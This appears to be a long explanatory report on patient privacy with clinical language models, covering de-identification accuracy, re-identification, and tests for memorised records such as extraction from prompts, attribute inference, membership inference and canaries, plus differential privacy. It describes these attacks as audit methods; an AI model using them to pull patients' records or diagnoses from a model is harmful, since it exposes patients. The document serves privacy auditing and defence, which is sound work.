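If a hospital runs the model on its own machines, no AI company receives the text. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran Google's Gemma 4 on a single workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. The model took about 0.4 seconds to search each nursing note for identifiers. More demanding work may need a larger model and far more expensive equipment. The hospital also becomes responsible for updates, backups and access, and an attacker who gets into its network may reach the model's logs.

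| Where the model runs | What it protects against | What remains exposed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Interception on the way; reuse for training, if the user opts out | Stored chats, staff review and changes in terms, usually without HIPAA protection | Free or a small subscription |
| Hosted service under a BAA | Reuse outside the contract; most stored copies, with zero retention | Uncovered features, outside tools and the provider's exceptions | Usage fees, legal review and careful configuration |
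| Hospital's own machines | Any copy reaching an AI company | The hospital's own logs, misuse by staff and attacks on its network | Equipment, specialist staff and often a less capable model |

None of this protects a note that a clinician pastes into a personal chatbot account. The hospital has no contract covering the disclosure, no log of what the clinician sent and no way to delete it. The chatbot provider may also train on the text unless the clinician has opted out. The note can still count as PHI even if the clinician deletes the patient's name.

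Banning unapproved tools is unlikely to be enough if the approved one is slow or hard to reach. The hospital should offer a convenient alternative and tell staff which account to use, since the safe and unsafe versions can have the same brand name. Individual clinicians can also accept the BAA for ChatGPT for Clinicians themselves, so a doctor may be using an eligible product that the hospital has never reviewed.

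### Removing identifiers before sending

A hospital can reduce the risk under any of these arrangements by removing identifiers before it sends the data, or by replacing them with codes and restoring the originals in the reply. Language models now remove identifiers well, but if the model used for this is itself hosted outside the hospital, the hospital still has to send it the original note. Palacios and colleagues addressed this by using hosted models under a BAA that prohibited both retaining the data and training on it.

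Recall is the share of true identifiers that a de-identifier removes, and precision is the share of its removals that were true identifiers. A de-identifier with low recall exposes patients, and one with low precision removes medical content. Accuracy is nearly useless here because so few words are identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) found that identifiers made up 3.65% of the words in 3,650 records from a UK hospital group, so a program that removed nothing would classify about 96% of the words correctly.

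Kuo and colleagues compared nine systems on these records, mostly imaging and pathology reports. Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 children's cancer notes containing 5,322 identifiers. Burkin used intensive-care nursing notes in which real identifiers had been replaced with realistic fakes, and combined Gemma 4 with fixed rules and, in one version, a smaller model trained on clinical notes.

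| Study | System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Microsoft Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| Kuo and colleagues | GPT-4, with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, with five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Burkin | Gemma 4, rules and clinical model | 98.9% | about 54% |
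| Burkin | Gemma 4 and rules | 96.5% | 83.2% |

The results in the table can't be ranked against each other because the notes and the scoring differ. Burkin counted an identifier as found if the program removed any part of it, while Palacios and colleagues counted partial removal as a miss. The table does show that recall means little by itself. Llama 3 8B had the highest recall, but about 12 of every 13 words it removed were not identifiers. Kuo and colleagues found that these included diagnoses and symptoms. Another small model, Gemma 7B, added invented medical history to the records.

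Small, specialised models can be better than chat-style language models at de-identification. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), small models of an older type (BERT and two relatives), fine-tuned for the task, reached 99% recall and precision. Chat-style models with 1 to 8 billion parameters reached 96% to 97% and mostly ran more slowly. However, small specialised models may not work well on another hospital's notes. Burkin cites one that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97%.

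De-identification performance also varies within one hospital. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.95 on general pathology reports and 0.67 on bone and joint X-ray reports. The pathology reports follow a template, whereas the X-ray reports are free text that mentions many fractures named after people. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), the F1 scores of three de-identifiers fell by 5% to 25% as notes got longer.

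Models often miss identifiers that are specific to one institution. In one run, these made up 61 of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 missed, and they were mostly abbreviations and building names. When Palacios and colleagues named four such categories in the prompt, the model caught 48 of the 61. They wrote the new instructions after studying errors on the same notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller. Any hospital could still easily try the method with its own list of buildings, clinics and pager formats.

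The human annotators had missed some of this shorthand too. Across the 100 notes, the models removed 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these, from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and confirmed them all. After the researchers corrected the labels in those ten notes, the original prompt's recall on them fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Recall on the full set would fall by less, because these were the worst cases, but published recall figures can be too high when annotators miss the same identifiers as the model.

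Asking a model to check its own work does not reliably help. When Burkin had Gemma 4 review the identifiers it had found and discard mistakes, recall fell by about 25 percentage points and precision rose by only 3. Palacios and colleagues tested 14 setups that used several models or several passes, and none had a higher F1 score than a single well-written prompt.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

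Suppose a hospital de-identifies 10,000 notes, each with 20 identifiers, at 99% recall. Of the 200,000 identifiers, 2,000 remain. If misses are independent, the chance that all 20 identifiers are removed from a note is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of the notes, some 1,800, still contain at least one. At 96% recall, 8,000 identifiers remain and 56% of notes contain at least one. The hospital would need 99.95% recall to reduce that share to 1%.

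In practice, misses cluster, because a program that doesn't recognise a building's name will probably miss it every time. If the 2,000 missed identifiers were grouped ten to a note, they would affect only 200 notes, but each note would reveal much more.

The harm also depends on which identifiers the system misses. In the UK records, only 31 of 6,901 names belonged to patients and almost all the rest to staff, so a system could miss every patient's name and still score above 99% recall on names. In the cancer notes, 72% of identifiers were dates. A hospital should therefore measure recall separately for patients' names, and count how many notes still contain at least one identifier of any kind.

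One defence that takes little work is to replace the identifiers that the program finds with realistic fakes. A surname the program missed stands out in a note where every other name reads "[NAME]", but a reader cannot easily pick it out among invented surnames. This works less well for details that someone could check against another source.

### Identifying patients without their names

A record can still identify a patient after every name has been removed. If a town hospital admits 30 people with heart failure in a month and only one is a 68-year-old woman, a neighbour who knows her age and when she fell ill could pick out her record. Safe Harbor removes the month and the town for this reason, but it leaves most of the clinical narrative, and a phrase such as "injured when the ferry hit the pier" can identify someone as surely as a phone number.

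Outsiders have re-identified patients in real records. Palacios and colleagues cite 2013 work by Latanya Sweeney on hospital discharge data from Washington State, which had no names or addresses but did include the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. Using news reports about 81 named patients, Sweeney matched 35 of them (43%) to a single record each. The rate would be lower for patients whose illness or injury had not made the news. The data was coded, though, and a full written note usually contains more details to match.

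Language models could make such matching easier, since they can compare a long narrative with many possible patients without someone reading each one. In 2024, John Morris and colleagues had a language model try to re-identify the patients in de-identified clinical notes. Palacios and colleagues conclude from that work that even strong de-identification systems leave notes vulnerable. Before releasing its notes, a hospital can run the same kind of attack on a sample of them to check for stories that identify a patient as well as missed names. Because some risk will remain, it can also release the notes only to named researchers who agree not to identify anyone, as the distributors of MIMIC do.

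## Measuring what a model remembers about patients

When a hospital trains a model on its own records, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may retain details of patients. Contracts and retention settings do not remove this risk. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights, or who can send the model prompts, can try to extract those details. Removing names before training lowers the risk but leaves most of each patient's history in the training data.

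Testers have to query the model and compare its output with the real records, because nobody can read a medical history directly from the model's weights. The four main ways of doing this require very different amounts of knowledge about the patient. A leak is much more dangerous if someone can trigger it with only an appointment reminder than if they need half the patient's chart.

### Continuing a real record

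In the most direct test, a tester gives the model the opening of a training record and checks whether it writes the rest. For the woman with heart failure, the tester might enter the first 50 tokens of her discharge summary and compare the continuation with the original. The tester needs the whole summary to score the result, although an attacker would need only the opening to prompt the model.

*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) borrows a formal definition of extractability from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token string p followed by s, and the model produces s when it starts from p and always chooses the most probable next token. Testers usually look for only part of s, a run of 30 or 50 tokens identical to the original, which is long enough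 to make a chance match unlikely. The test works only on models that generate text, so a fine-tuned BERT-type model that labels words as names or dates requires a different one, as *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) applied the 30-token measure to several medical models. One was Me-LLaMA, whose medical training text included MIMIC-III notes. When given the first 50 tokens of each note, Me-LLaMA produced a match for 15.3% of notes, compared with 0.1% for its base model, LLaMA 2.

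They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System with the identifiers left in. Fine-tuning made the models more useful. LLaMA 3's first suggestion was right for 54.8% of patients, up from 48.6%. Fine-tuning also made both models reproduce more of the records. The table gives the share of records with at least one 30-token match.

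| Prompt length | LLaMA 3, before | LLaMA 3, after | Med-LLaMA3, before | Med-LLaMA3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% | 8.8% | 30.5% |

With the longest prompts, the models matched 7% to 9% of the records before fine-tuning, although they had presumably never seen those records. Hospital records are repetitive, and a long prompt gives a model plenty of text to copy. The relevant figure is therefore the increase after fine-tuning, about 21 percentage points. Even that probably overstates how much the models retained about particular patients, because fine-tuning also taught them Yale's standard phrases. A stricter comparison would test the fine-tuned model on patients whose records the developer kept out of training.

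The fine-tuned LLaMA 3 also reproduced 3,192 items of PHI across the 10,000 training records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A program found the candidates, and people checked each one against the patient's chart. This confirms that the items were correct, but not that the model had memorised them. Some ages could be correct by chance, and there is no count from held-out records for comparison.

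Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs and found 98 pieces of potentially sensitive information outside the usual definition of PHI. One output could contain several. The 200 outputs all overlapped noticeably with the original records, so a random sample would probably contain fewer. Of the 98 items, 32 mentioned a relative who had supplied the medical history, 29 were laboratory or similar findings, and 19 concerned alcohol, drug or other substance use. The reviewers found another 30 items of PHI that the program had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers.

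Later training does not reliably erase memorised text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Meditron-7B, on exam questions and checked which passages it still reproduced from its earlier training. With 500-token prompts, 87% of the passages that either version reproduced were common to both, so about 93% of what the original version reproduced had survived. With 50-token prompts, the overlap was 72%. These passages came from published clinical guidelines, and nearly half of a sample of 400 were copies of one website's disclaimer. The result is therefore weak evidence about patient records, but it is a good reason to test the final version of a model rather than assume that fine-tuning has removed memorised text.

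Boilerplate inflates the results for clinical notes too. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then prompted it with details of a patient's latest appointment. Of the notes it generated, 95.9% contained at least one 30-token match with that patient's real notes. But 36% of the matching tokens were template text, such as "negative for chest pain", and 45% of the matching passages also occurred in other patients' notes. The remaining overlap is still serious. The generated notes with a match drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's real notes, although the prompt described only one visit.

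### Inferring a hidden diagnosis

A model can reveal that a patient has HIV without reproducing any text from the chart. This kind of leak is called attribute inference. To test for it, a tester removes the diagnosis from a record, prompts the model with part of the rest, generates many continuations and counts how many contain the diagnosis. An attacker would have to know the details used in the prompt, and the tester also has to know the true diagnosis to count the matches.

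Memorization is hard to measure because a good medical model should be able to infer diagnoses. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A model can reasonably infer the disease from a prompt that mentions weight loss and a cough. But it breaches the patient's privacy if the prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, and it predicts tuberculosis because this patient had it in the training data.

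They ran six tests on EHRMamba2, an EHR foundation model trained on MIMIC-IV. The tests check how closely a forecast follows the real record, whether it includes a sensitive diagnosis, whether a diagnosis can be inferred from the model's internal summary of a patient, whether a patient was in the training data, whether a prediction depends on a personal detail such as age, and whether small groups are at greater risk. For sensitive diagnoses, they report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

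| What the prompt contained | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes of the record | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

An attacker who knows more about a patient can therefore learn more. But 50 codes contain more medical clues than ten, so these scores would probably also rise for patients the model had never seen. In one suspicious case, the prompt described little more than a 48-year-old's emergency visit and history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The model could be recalling this patient's record, but it could also be inferring alcohol abuse from the falls, since heavy drinking is a common cause of falling.

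Tonekaboni and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by changing the patient's age and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the model still predicts hepatitis C for someone a few years older or younger, it is probably using a general pattern. If the prediction appears only at the patient's exact age, the model has probably memorised the patient. In the two cases they discuss, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions held across similar ages. A gradual change with age would prove little, because age affects the risk of most diseases.

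Held-out patients allow a cleaner comparison. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They selected 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients, all with depression, and prompted the model with the shortest opening of each patient's record that distinguished the patient from everyone else in the training data. They generated 20 continuations per patient, or 6,000 per group, then repeated this for patients without a depression diagnosis.

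| Patients | In training | Held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With depression | 982 continuations (16.4%) | 1,010 (16.8%) | −0.5 points |
| Without depression | 658 continuations (11.0%) | 719 (12.0%) | −1.0 points |

The comparison gave no clear evidence that the model had memorised which training patients had depression. For training patients, it produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations when the patient had one and 11.0% when the patient didn't, a gap of 5.4 points. The gap was almost 5 points for held-out patients, about whom the model cannot have memorised anything. Their openings must therefore contain some medical information that points towards depression, which could easily be mistaken for leakage if only training patients were examined. The difference between the two gaps is about half a point, which is well within chance.

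This does not rule out a small leak. For patients with depression, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between training and held-out patients runs from −2.6 to +1.6 points. The short prompts also limited the test. About a third of patients with depression had their first depression code after the 1,000th token of the record, too late for many continuations to reach it.

Ronaghi and colleagues used a similar comparison on their text model and did find recall. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they chose 400 patients, half from the training data, and matched the two groups on age, sex and number of notes. The table shows the results averaged over the six diagnoses.

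| What the attacker knows | AUROC for training patients | Excess over matched held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | +0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | +0.22 |

The last row contains only non-medical details that a relative or billing clerk could get from an appointment reminder. The AUROC was highest for abortion (0.91) and HIV (0.82), both about 0.3 higher than for held-out patients. Also giving the model the opening of the latest note made it copy more text but did not improve its overall recovery of diagnoses.

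These scores count only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. For abortion and HIV, that was about a third of notes on average across the prompts. The accuracy of the disclosures also depends on how common the condition is. When the model indicated that a training patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half the patients in that test had had one. Among all the patients in its training data, 7.7% had. At that prevalence, with the same error rates, about 80% of the disclosures would be correct.

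Anyone repeating this test should have people check the results. GPT-5 judged whether each note revealed a diagnosis, but it was unreliable when the only evidence was a symptom. Reviewers overturned 890 of its 1,084 positive judgments in those cases.

### Deciding whether a patient was in the training data

In a membership inference test, the tester already has a patient's record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. The simplest method is to measure the probability the model assigns to the record, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. A more complex method uses shadow models, which *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) traces to work by Shokri and colleagues in 2017. The tester trains several models on data they control, observes those models' outputs on records that were and were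 not in the training data, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two. The tester then applies the classifier to the outputs of the real model.

An attacker needs the candidate record, or a large part of it, and usually some access to the model's probabilities. A tester also needs a list of who was in the training data. A successful attack can reveal new information about a person even though the attacker already had the record. For example, if a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, membership in the training data reveals that the person has had cancer, even if the attacker's copy of the record does not mention it.

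Average results for this test are mostly weak. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared up to 1,024 tokens from each of 10,000 records and found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) reports limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a clinical question-answering model.

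An attack's low average success can hide a few badly exposed patients. Suppose an attack identifies 50 out of 10,000 training patients with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUROC is 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.5, or 0.5025, which almost anyone would consider safe. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) audited medical AI models patient by patient and found that averages severely understated the risk to some individuals. For some patients, the attack succeeded almost every time.

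Published scores are also hard to compare. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* examines four models that generate artificial patient records, all with published membership inference results. One evaluation reports AUROC, another reports accuracy, and a third ignores the order of events in each record. A hospital that wants to compare two such models would have to run the same attack on both.

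### Recovering planted labels

A canary is a random label or string that a developer plants in training data to test whether a model memorises it. Medical knowledge does not help a model predict a random value, so canaries separate memorisation from informed guessing. The tester has to control the training, so a hospital cannot use this test on a model it has bought.

Stibbe and colleagues trained a second version of their model in which every patient's record ended with a randomly assigned label, A or B. They then gave the model each record up to the label and measured π, the probability it gave to the correct label when only A and B were possible. Each patient's memorisation score is

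μ = 2π − 1

so that 0 means no preference, 1 means certainty about the correct label and −1 means certainty about the wrong one. If the model has memorised nothing, scores above and below zero should be about equally common.

Early in training, the AUROC for recovering training patients' labels was 0.512. It rose to 0.549 when the model predicted held-out records best, then levelled off. For held-out patients, it stayed at chance, between 0.498 and 0.503.

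The model had therefore retained something, but very little about any one person. At its best point, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1 and 22,311 scored below −0.1. The excess of 8,218 patients, or 3.6% of the total, is evidence of memorisation, but nobody could tell from the scores which patients made up the excess. Only one patient scored above 0.5, and one below −0.5. The continuation test on the version without canaries gave a similar result. With 320 to 400 tokens of context, the model predicted the next 100 tokens only 0.6 to 0.7 points more accurately for training patients than for held-out ones.

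A weak result could also mean that the test is not sensitive enough. To check, Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model by training it on only 1,000 patients. It recovered the training patients' labels with an AUROC of 1.000, and continued their records almost perfectly when it had enough context. On held-out patients its AUROC was 0.500, but it still strongly preferred one answer (a score beyond 0.5 in either direction) for 23,124 of 28,560 patients. It was correct for about half of those, so a confident answer is not evidence that a model has seen a patient before.

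Canaries also have limits. A model can retain a label without retaining a diagnosis that someone could extract. The version with canaries also differs from the model a hospital would use, although the two performed almost equally well on five forecasting tasks, with average AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.817.

### Why the studies disagree

Ronaghi and colleagues' model leaked badly, while Stibbe and colleagues' full-size model hardly leaked at all, probably in large part because they were trained on different kinds of data. Ronaghi and colleagues used identifiable notes, in which the same name and date of birth appeared repeatedly with a patient's history and could later be used to retrieve it. Stibbe and colleagues used MIMIC-IV's coded records, which contain no names, and their model's whole vocabulary was 4,509 tokens, most of which many patients share.

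Clinicians also copy text from one note into the next, so a model may be trained on the same sentence about a patient many times in a single pass through the data. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Small edits to the copied text offer little protection. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

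Model size also affects memorization. The text model had 9 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as the 49.5 million in the EHR model. Within the Meditron family, Li and colleagues found that the 70B model reproduced 21.8% of the clinical guidelines tested, compared with 10.5% for the 7B model. Memorization probably depends on size relative to the amount of training data. Stibbe and colleagues trained two EHR models of the same size, but the full one had about 217 parameters per patient and the overfitted one had 49,500. When a small hospital fine-tunes a large model on a few hundred patients, the ratio is closer to that of the overfitted model.

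A memorization result can depend on the choice of baseline. Li and colleagues removed one answer option from each exam question in a training set and asked models to supply it. After fine-tuning, Med-LLaMA3 reproduced the exact option 18.1% of the time. That is about 4 points more than LLaMA 3 (14.2%) and 12 points more than the older LLaMA 1 (6.0%). LLaMA 3 may already have been trained on the questions, in which case the 4-point increase would understate the effect of fine-tuning. LLaMA 1 was not trained on them, but it is a weaker model and would get fewer options right anyway, so the 12-point increase would overstate the effect.

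The same phrase can also refer to different measures that aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues count the share of records with at least one 30-token match. Ronaghi and colleagues also report the share of the generated text that lies within such matches. This share reached 85.6% when the prompt included the opening of the patient's latest note.

### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues found that membership inference succeeded disproportionately often for patients from groups underrepresented in the data, whether by disease, race, insurance, sex or type of scan. Nature Asia's summary of the study lists people with rare diseases among these groups. The number of highly exposed patients also grew substantially with model capacity. According to the Technical University of Munich (2026), the researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing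 a model.

Rarity only partly explains what a model memorises. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues audited fine-tuned medical imaging models and found that the rarest class of image was not the most memorised, and that how distinctive the images looked also mattered. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no memorised cases among patients over 85, even though this group made up only about 5% of the data. When they prompted the model with diagnoses and procedures that occurred only once, they found two worrying results, but in both the rare code (dependence on sedatives, for example) already pointed to the sensitive condition.

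A hospital choosing patients for these tests should therefore include people with rare diseases, people with unusual combinations of conditions, and people with long records full of copied text. The woman with heart failure has a common illness, but years of repeated notes could make her more exposed than a patient with a rare disease who visited once.

Memorisation can harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records shifts a model's predictions for that patient's later records, including some in which their health has changed. A patient who has recovered could receive their old diagnosis because the prediction is based on the patient's identity instead of signs of the disease.

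### When trained weights count as personal data

If weights count as personal data under GDPR, a hospital that shares its model also shares patient data. The usual conditions for processing health data then apply, and patients' rights to access and erasure may extend to the model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that the weights of a language model contain no personal data, even if its outputs sometimes do. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was stricter in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and told regulators to decide case by case.

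Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training subjects' personal data from the model itself or that queries would produce such data, deliberately or by accident. The opinion lists attribute inference, membership inference and the reproduction of training data among the attacks that developers should test for, so results like those above are relevant evidence.

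*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) treats the developer as the controller, the party responsible under GDPR for decisions about training and deployment. A company that offers the model through an API shares responsibility if its system exposes signals that allow membership inference. According to the same analysis, the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk from memorised sensitive data but does not explicitly mention membership inference.

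Ronaghi and colleagues' model would almost certainly count as personal data, since a name and some appointment details are enough to retrieve parts of a patient's history. A developer could reasonably argue that a model like the full-size one Stibbe and colleagues trained is anonymous, particularly as the records contained no names. The developer would still need results for the most exposed patients, because a few could be identified with near certainty even if the average result is close to chance.

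## Reducing leaks from models trained on patient records

Developers can reduce memorisation before, during or after training. The easier measures help, but they lack the guarantee that differential privacy provides. In most experiments on clinical text, however, differential privacy has greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Removing copied text and limiting passes

Models memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so the first step is to delete repeats. Standard tools look for exact copies, such as any run of 50 identical tokens, and can easily miss repeated text in hospital notes because clinicians edit it. For example, a paragraph about a woman with heart failure might appear in 20 of her notes, with her weight, a date and a dose updated each time. If a few words change in every stretch of 50 tokens, the tool finds nothing to delete.

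Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of these near-copies by planting 100-token canaries, along with altered copies, in the training text of four small language models. They then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect on a membership test. An altered copy was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one when 10 of the 100 tokens were replaced, about 0.8 after some other light edits, and 0.13 to 0.19 when half the tokens were replaced. If each of the woman's 19 altered paragraphs counted as 0.6 of an exact copy, they and the original would together have about the effect of 12 exact copies.

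The experiment used general text, so the numbers for hospital notes may differ. Shilov and colleagues also found that memorisation depends mostly on shared tokens and very little on shared meaning. A developer therefore has to search each patient's notes for passages that nearly match and keep one version of each. The drawback is that the training data no longer shows which findings persisted from visit to visit.

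Each extra pass over the training data also repeats everything in it. Ronaghi and colleagues made three passes over their notes but did not test whether fewer would have leaked less. Extra passes often don't improve the model either. In *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?* (Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024), models trained for five passes without privacy protection did best on validation records after the second. Stopping there does not reduce performance, but it does not prevent memorisation. The health-record model that Stibbe and colleagues tested with canaries had already retained some of the labels by that point.

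### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and O any set of models it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

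When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the model reveals little about whether the record was in the training data. δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, recommends a δ of at most 1/n for n training records.

The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies the ordinary training step. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to shift each of the model's weights to reduce its error. One private step goes as follows:

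1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example i in a batch of B examples.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise: g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ clipped gᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I)), where σ sets the amount of noise.
4. Shift the weights θ by a small multiple of the result: θ ← θ − ηg̃.

With C = 1, B = 500 and σ = 1, the woman's record can move the average by at most 1/500, or 0.002, however unusual it is. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 in any one direction, so it hides her contribution well. A pattern shared by 400 of the 500 patients can move the average by up to 0.8, far more than the noise. A pattern shared by only three patients is about as weak as the noise, and the model may never learn it.

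Every training step uses some of the privacy budget ε. Adding up the amounts used gives a valid total, but Mohammadi and colleagues explain that more careful accounting gives a lower one, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Querying the finished model doesn't use any more of the budget, but retraining it on the same patients does, so a hospital that updates its model every year has to keep a running total.

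### What a privacy budget promises

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's record was in the training data. When δ is 0, training is at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given model with her record as without it. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds can rise from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, which is a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table also shows the limit for an attacker who starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

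| ε | Maximum certainty, starting from even odds | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 29% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

These figures are upper limits on what any attack could achieve, and known attacks achieve much less. Still, at ε = 8 the guarantee alone gives a patient almost no protection from someone who already has some suspicion that the patient's record was in the training data.

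Verbal labels for the privacy budget ε are unhelpful because they are inconsistent. Mohammadi and colleagues class budgets of about 5 to 10 as "strong" protection. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes ε = 10 as "moderate" in its abstract and "weak" in its methods.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' training data had 14 notes each on average. If a developer treats each note as a record, removing a patient with 14 notes means applying the inequality 14 times, and e^ε becomes e^(14ε). A budget of 1 per note is then a budget of 14 per patient, which gives the patient very little protection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this by merging each patient's chest X-ray reports before training.

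### What it costs in accuracy

Most of these experiments use records from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data. Dadsetan and colleagues trained models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared several privacy-preserving methods on a similar task, using a model with 1 billion parameters. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) predicted length of stay in four bands. Bhattacharjee and colleagues detected 14 kinds of finding in chest X-ray reports.

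| Study | Measure | ε | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dadsetan and colleagues, GatorTron | F1 | 9.97 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Dadsetan and colleagues, Meditron-7B | F1 | 9.97 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Dufour and Duncan | F1 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Dufour and Duncan | F1 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Soleymani and colleagues | Accuracy | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Weighted F1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

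The X-ray result looks far better than the others, probably because the task is easier. A radiology report usually names its findings outright, whereas assigning diagnosis codes requires piecing together diagnoses from a long summary, and some of the codes are fairly rare. The weighted F1 score also counts findings correctly marked as absent, and most findings are absent. The 0.90 comes from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. Full fine-tuning without privacy protection reached 0.96, so the total drop was about 0.07. The ε is also somewhat doubtful because the formula given for the noise omits both δ and the number of training steps.

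Distillation gave Dufour and Duncan their best result at ε = 6. They trained two larger models privately, one to write artificial discharge summaries and one to score each summary for the 50 codes, and then trained the small model on the scored summaries. This took 49 hours on one graphics card, compared with 3 hours for ordinary LoRA training. At ε = 2, training the small model directly worked better, because distillation splits the privacy budget between two models. They ran each setting once and used only the first 512 tokens of each summary, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

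Their membership attack had an AUROC of 0.57 against the model trained without differential privacy and about 0.5 against every private one. By these figures, a hospital would give up more than a third of the model's F1 score to stop an attack that hardly worked. The better argument for differential privacy is that it limits what the model can leak about every patient, including the few whose higher risk doesn't show in an average score. The attack results also don't help in choosing ε, since the AUROC was about 0.5 at both ε = 2 and ε = 6.

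*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tests medical question answering after fine-tuning on clinical notes. Private fine-tuning cut GPT-2's accuracy by 9.3% on one set of questions and 32.5% on another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A newer small model, Qwen-3-0.6B, scored higher without fine-tuning than after either kind. A hospital should first compare a model's accuracy with and without fine-tuning, because a model never trained on its patients' records cannot have memorised those records.

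### Why small groups can lose more

Clipping reduces the influence of unusual patients more than that of typical ones, because a model makes larger errors on patients unlike most in its training data, and larger errors produce longer gradients. If the clipping limit C is 0.5, a typical patient's gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, but an unusual patient's gradient of length 5 is shortened to 0.5, a 90% reduction.

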